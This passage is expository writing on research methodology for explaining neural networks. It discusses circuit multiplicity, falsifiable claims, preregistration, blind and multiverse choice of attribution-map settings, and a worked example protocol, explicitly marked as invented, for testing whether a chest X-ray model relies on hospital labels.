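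Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternative explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit allowed, on average, about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, making more than 45,000 explanations in total. The median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

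Some of these explanations may differ only in a connection that hardly matters. Méloux and colleagues also stress that these toy networks are very different from language models. Nobody can list every circuit in a large model. Even in a network only somewhat larger than the toy ones, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

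Preferring simpler circuits did not single out one explanation in their experiments. If the same is true of language models, researchers could end up publishing whichever circuit seems tidiest to them, even if every reported score is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

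## Safeguards against confirmation through tuning

Researchers occasionally say that they tuned an explanation until it matched what people expected. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020), which explains a classifier of tissue images, reports that manual tuning had produced results matching the areas medical experts had outlined. It automated the search because manual tuning takes a long time and heatmaps are hard to compare by eye without a defined measure. A larger risk than these practical problems is that manual tuning could have produced equally reassuring maps for a classifier that relied on something outside the outlined areas.

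### Stating a claim so that it can fail

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) compares looking at visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people read their own ideas into inkblots. Part of the problem is that many claims about networks are too vague to be proven wrong. If an analyst claims that a network "looks at the horse", a map can seem to confirm this whether 30% or 80% of its scores are on the horse.

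They show how to strengthen a claim in steps, using neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves.

- **Very weak:** These neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because nobody has said what a foundation is.
- **Weak:** If these neurons matter, we should find some. This is testable, but finding them doesn't show that the network needs them.
- **Average:** If the network needs them, switching them off should lower its accuracy.
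- **Strong:** Switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If the network instead spreads the feature over many neurons, removing the right combination of neurons should do more damage than removing single ones.

The last version names a rival account and a result that would favour that rival. A comparable claim about the horse would be that erasing it lowers the class score more than erasing an equal area of background does, and that erasing the watermark changes the score by less than a stated amount. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting such numbers before the analysis, because a researcher who misses a stated threshold can't then switch to a weaker claim unnoticed. The threshold still has to be one that a wrong account would probably fail to meet.

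A claim can also pass its test and still be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. In that text, a neuron that responds to doctors behaves exactly like one that responds to men. Only sentences about women who are doctors, or men who are not, can show whether the model infers gender from profession.

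### Fixing the settings first

An analyst who has committed to 15% noise before computing any maps can't switch to 10% just because the horse looks clearer. Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data, makes this commitment checkable. For an attribution study, the record should include every setting as well as the hypothesis. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) warns that a hypothesis stated in advance can itself drive a biased analysis. An analyst who registers "the network uses the horse" but leaves the noise level open can still pick the level that shows the horse most clearly.

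The case for preregistration comes mostly from other sciences. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes a similar project in cancer biology, which managed to repeat 50 of 193 experiments and found effects 85% smaller on average.

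These figures show that there was a problem, but they don't show that preregistration solves it. The evidence that it helps is less direct. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which would be expected if preregistration left less room for choosing a favourable analysis. But researchers who preregister may also be more careful, or may test ideas that are less likely to be true. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that researchers recommend the practice overall but say it can cause stress and lengthen projects.

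Readers also need to know when the researchers wrote the plan. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means that the researchers saved a file on their own system with its date and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but an outsider has to hold a copy to prove when that was. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) used a repository that is not public, and its researchers acknowledge that they wrote the plan for their third study after seeing the results of the first two.

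*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard. The researchers had outside services timestamp their plan before they generated the experiment's random assignment. The plan included the sentence they would publish under each possible verdict, and the verdict was "not supported". The researchers call this procedural side the harder half of the work.

Plans also change for good reasons. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated interpretability, lists its deviations and when the researchers decided on each one. For example, they discarded a first set of text samples before scoring any of them, because of how the samples were distributed. A reader can judge that decision much more easily than one made after seeing the scores.

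### A prediction that came out backwards

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) is a preregistered study of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature has one recognisable meaning.

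Richards predicted that the space of activations would be more curved in directions that carry meaning. To measure curvature, the analyst picks a plane in that space, carries a pair of reference directions around a small loop in it, and records how far they have rotated. The rotation divided by the loop's area is the holonomy, which is zero on a flat surface. Richards mainly compared planes spanned by two active features with planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature, at 390 points from Wikipedia articles.

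An effect had to reach 25% to count as material, which is log 1.25, or 0.223, on the logarithmic scale of the analysis. The rule for the verdict used the 95% confidence interval:

- **Corroborated:** The whole interval is above the threshold.
- **Falsified:** The whole interval is below it.
- **Inconclusive:** The interval includes the threshold.
- **Undefined:** The data do not allow a fair comparison.

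The planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy than the others (estimate −0.294, interval −0.440 to −0.149). This was the reverse of the prediction, which was therefore falsified under the rule.

There is good evidence that the difference is negative, but not that it is as large as the study's own threshold. The interval runs from 14% less to 36% less, and a material reduction by the same standard would be 20% (a factor of 1/1.25). If Richards had applied the rule in the opposite direction, the result would have been inconclusive.

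Richards also chose the settings without using the main results. He set the cut-off for rejecting unsuitable planes with throwaway synthetic points, and the sample size with a pilot on reserved passages. Richards then found that the pilot had measured variance at the wrong place in the model, corrected this using only reserved passages, and froze the plan again before measuring the main sample. The record is in Richards's own public repository, where readers can inspect its history, but an independent registry would be stronger evidence of the dates.

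The plan could not guarantee that the comparison isolated meaning. The active planes used the strongest suitable pair of features at each point, so feature strength might explain the result. In a later check, a measure of distortion in the transported directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference. One planned check turned out to be impossible because 390 points are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,304 dimensions.

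### Tuning on separate data

When there is no good reason to prefer a setting in advance, the analyst has to tune it. Tuning on separate pictures keeps the analyst from fitting the setting to the maps that will appear in the paper, but it doesn't help if the target is wrong. When Liu and colleagues tested their gaze-fitted maps on new pictures, faithfulness still fell slightly in most comparisons for image classifiers.

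Models with planted features provide a better target for tuning, because the analyst can favor settings that reveal a cue people would not expect. This requires training or building extra models, and the chosen setting may still miss cues unlike the planted ones.

Tuning to a faithfulness score is the other common option. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a search can optimise such a score by finding an order for removing pixels that disrupts the model without describing how it works. Retraining the model after removing pixels has a different fault. If the tester removes the highest-scoring pixels first, pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the picture, and these often lie on the object, so the retrained model can still recognise it.

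Integrated Gradients did poorly in the retraining benchmark of Hooker and colleagues partly because of how the test treated negative scores. When Cai and colleagues removed pixels by absolute score instead, accuracy fell 6% below the level for random removal. An analyst who tunes a setting with one test should check it with a different test, on pictures not used in the tuning.

### Choosing without knowing the setting

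In a blind choice, a colleague or a script replaces the names of the settings with codes, and the analyst picks a map without knowing which setting produced it. This keeps the analyst's preference for a familiar default or for their own method from influencing the choice. Blinding can fail because some settings are easy to recognise. For example, an occlusion map made with a 5-pixel patch looks much finer than one made with a 53-pixel patch.

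A more serious weakness is that the codes don't hide the horse, so an analyst who expects the classifier to use the horse can still pick the map that marks it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, note that people can't tell whether an unexpected map comes from a faulty explanation method or a flawed model.

The choice of settings is safer if the analyst sees only coded faithfulness scores, without the maps. If the maps matter, a colleague can mix maps from two models, one of which relies on a watermark, and ask the analyst to identify which model produced each map. The best setting is the one that makes the two models easiest to tell apart, and an analyst can't do well at this task just by preferring maps that highlight horses.

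### Reporting every setting

Readers who know that an analyst tried 12 settings can give less weight to a convincing map. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports the search ranges and final values for methods in its comparison. For one method, the chosen value of the setting ε was 0.01 on a dataset of rice grains and 200 on a dataset of bankruptcies. Using a single default for all the datasets would have produced a very different comparison.

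The list should include early trials too, even maps that an analyst glanced at in a notebook and deleted. Vaccaro's preregistration template similarly has researchers report how many versions of a prompt they tried before settling on one, since they may have kept the version that gave the expected result. This safeguard depends on analysts' honesty and memory, though software that logs every run would help with memory.

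In a multiverse analysis, researchers report the result for every reasonable combination of choices. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* for the processing of raw data, where researchers can reasonably exclude, transform and code observations in several ways. They used research on whether fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes as their example, and found that analysing a single version of the data could mislead. For attribution methods, the analyst would compute maps for every combination of settings in the feasible set.

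Vaccaro examined whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to shift an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as a test of robustness.

If 20 of 24 settings in a multiverse mark the horse, however, this doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that the classifier uses it. Eighteen of the 24 might be small variations on one method and share a tendency to mark strong edges. Averaging the maps can also mislead. If half mark only the horse and half mark only the watermark, their average marks both, although no single setting gave that explanation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) raises this problem for sets of equally acceptable models, where the average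 explanation may not be supported by any one model.

It is usually better to show how the result changes with each setting. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) does this when measuring how much different models' attributions agree. Researchers often compare only the top-scoring features and have to choose a cut-off, so the study plots the agreement for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%.

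Someone still has to decide which settings belong in the set, as with the Mean Resilience Rank. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) observe that analytical choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Writing one sentence in favour of each setting before running anything would rule out some of the weakest.

### Where explanations stop changing

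Another approach is to look for settings at which the explanation is stable. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Graziani and colleagues (2021) adjusted a setting step by step, tracked when the explanations converged, and so identified stable regions to choose from. This prevents an analyst from picking a value that happens to give a plausible map when neighbouring values give quite different ones.

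Choosing settings by the stability of the explanations works best for settings that control precision, such as the number of samples. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 samples each time and keeping the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The paper proposes adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable.

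*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes the same problem with a model that reads pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default of 5,000 samples, LIME highlighted different words from one run to the next. The explanations became repeatable at about 50,000 samples, but each then took minutes instead of seconds.

More samples bring LIME closer to the explanation it would give with unlimited samples, whereas changing a noise level or a baseline changes the explanation a method converges to. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* found that SmoothGrad converges with fewer noisy copies of the input when the noise is smaller. An analyst who chose the noise level by speed of convergence would reduce it almost to zero and end up with nearly the plain gradient.

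Choosing settings for stability can even favour a known fault. In the earlier LRP example, with contributions of +3 and −2, the gamma rule gives the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 when γ is 1, 1.06 and −0.06 when γ is 10, and 1.01 and −0.01 when γ is 100. As γ grows, the scores converge to those of the α = 1, β = 0 rule, which loses the distinction between classes. A method that returned the same explanation for every input would be even more stable, but its explanations would carry no information about the input.

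Explanations can also be stable in more than one region of settings. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* varied the strength of regularisation, a training setting that penalises complicated models, and found coherent explanations at both ends of the range with a narrow transition between them. In such a case, checking for stability can rule out the transition, but choosing between the ends requires a test of faithfulness.

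### Keeping the less tidy map

Ahmed and Syfullah (August 2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs, some of which differ only in the bend of one finger. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, which weights each position separately instead of averaging the gradient over the whole grid. They chose the method with the broader maps because its maps were more faithful.

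The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and fitted closely around the fingers, where a person would expect the evidence to be. The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and extended slightly beyond it. Ahmed and Syfullah tested both on 200 pictures, with a control that ranked the pixels at random.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop in confidence with only the marked area visible |
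|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not measured |

The researchers concluded that the network draws on evidence from the whole hand, and they used Grad-CAM for the rest of their analysis. They also randomised the network's last stage and output layer, after which the maps no longer focused on the hand.

The deletion scores are the most convincing part of this evidence. The drop in confidence partly reflects the size of the map, since a smaller visible area gives the network less information, and insertion tends to favour broad, solid regions. Both tests also used blur as the replacement, so a different replacement might have changed the gap. Even so, Ahmed and Syfullah rejected a tidy, plausible map for a stated reason that readers can check.

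Both kinds of map highlighted the hand, so choosing between them didn't test whether the network also used the background. Swapping the pictures' backgrounds would test that more directly.

### A worked protocol for a chest X-ray model

The following protocol is an invented example that nobody has run, and a real study would need to justify the thresholds it uses. In it, a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at two hospitals, each of which prints its own label in the corner of the film.

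**The claim.** The model relies on the lungs and hardly at all on the hospital's label. The analyst defines two quantities:

- **Label effect:** the average absolute change in the predicted probability when the analyst replaces the label with the other hospital's.
- **Lung effect:** how much further the probability falls when the analyst replaces the lungs in a pneumonia film with healthy lungs than when the analyst replaces an equal area elsewhere.

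The claim is wrong if the label effect is above 0.05 or the lung effect is below 0.20. As in the horse study, the analyst tests this with edits and without any attribution map. The map is used separately to show doctors where the evidence lies in a particular film.

The test uses 400 new films, 100 for each combination of hospital and diagnosis, so the label's effect can be measured both when the label agrees with the diagnosis and when it contradicts it. If the effect varies between films with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean effect is 0.1/√400 = 0.005. The 95% interval is then about ±0.01, which is narrow enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.05.

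The analyst lists 12 feasible settings for the maps. Nine use occlusion, with patches of 16, 32 or 64 pixels filled with grey, blur or healthy tissue. Three use Integrated Gradients, with a blurred copy of the film, the average film or a sample of healthy films as the baseline. The analyst excludes a white baseline because it would give white letters no attribution, and a black one because it would give the dark areas of the lungs little. The analyst also removes the labels from the baseline films, since a label present in both the film and the baseline would cancel out.

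To choose the map setting, the analyst trains two practice models of the same design as the real one. The label determines the diagnosis in the first model's training data and is random in the second's. The analyst then swaps labels to confirm that the first model relies on them and the second does not. A script measures how much of each map's total absolute score falls on the label and reports the results under code names. Without having seen any maps, the analyst picks the setting with the largest gap between the two models. For example, a setting that puts 70% of the score on the label for the first model and 4% for the second beats one that puts 30% and 2% there.

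As a control, the analyst makes a sham edit by cutting out each film's label and pasting it back. If this changes the probability by more than 0.01 on average, the model is reacting to traces of the editing, and the verdict is "undefined". The chosen setting must also pass a randomisation test.

The analyst submits the model file, the list of films, the code, the chosen setting and the decision rule to an outside registry for timestamping, then runs the test once. The test supports the claim if both intervals lie entirely on the side of their thresholds that the claim predicts, and refutes it if either interval lies entirely on the opposite side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

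| Label effect (95% interval) | Lung effect (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) | Supported |
| 0.12 (0.11 to 0.13) | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) | Refuted: the model also uses the label |
| 0.05 (0.04 to 0.06) | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | Refuted: the model relies too little on the lungs |

In the second row, a map could be faithful and have most of its scores on the lungs, yet the claim would still be false. A doctor who read only the map might well have accepted the claim.

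The analyst publishes the verdict, every deviation from the plan and when it happened, and the real model's maps under all 12 settings, with the chosen setting marked. If the edits show no reliance on the label but the chosen map highlights it strongly, the analyst reports that the map failed on this model. The analyst also reports how many films' diagnoses changed with the label. Even if none of the 400 did, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (3 divided by 400, a standard approximation for a 95% limit). The conclusion covers only the printed label. The model could still identify a hospital by its scanner's contrast or the way its staff crop the films.

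### Leaving room to explore

One objection to fixing everything in advance is that research on explanations is young, and researchers will miss what they did not think to look for. Lange and colleagues agree that exploration is essential. In exploratory work, researchers deliberately use their freedom to raise the chance of an unexpected discovery. Lange and colleagues criticize studies of methods for often presenting exploratory results as if they were confirmed.

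Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition as a source of hypotheses. Smilkov and colleagues could have compared noise levels by eye, as they did, then fixed one and tested it on new pictures. Such a test takes much less work for attribution methods than for psychology, because an analyst can run a few hundred unused pictures through the same model instead of recruiting new participants.

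Preregistered studies can also include exploration. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models express confidence, both hypotheses in the pilot plan failed. The researchers reported this, then investigated a pattern they had noticed in the data and labelled those results exploratory. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports 14 predictions and how confident the researchers had been in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. The researchers also revised their plan between experiments, but fixed the new predictions before they had the new data.

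### Making explanations understandable

The other objection, that a faithful map is useless if nobody can read it, is a good reason to measure readability but a poor reason to combine it with faithfulness in one score. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a card that reports four properties of an explanation separately: consistency, plausibility, fidelity (the paper's word for faithfulness) and usefulness. The paper calls a map for pneumonia plausible if it marks the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. For a model that relies on the hospital's label, such a map would score high on plausibility and low on fidelity, and a combined score could hide the difference.

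*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly recommends separate checks of LIME's stability across runs, its deletion and insertion scores, and its overlap with the regions that experts mark.

An analyst can still use readability to choose among settings that are about equally faithful. For example, they might fix a margin of 0.01 in advance and take the most readable setting whose faithfulness score is within that margin of the best. Occlusion would have qualified under this rule in the search over methods for matching social media posts. The analyst has even more freedom with colours and captions, provided they don't change the order of the scores or hide part of the map.

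Researchers also need a better test of readability than whether people like the map. Leavitt and Morcos recommend controlled experiments with users, and cite two in which people tried to predict a model's answers. Attribution maps didn't improve the predictions in one experiment and helped only a little in the other. For the X-ray model, the researchers could show doctors a film and its map and ask what the model would answer if the label changed. Doctors whom a plausible map had misled would tend to get this wrong, however clear they found the map.
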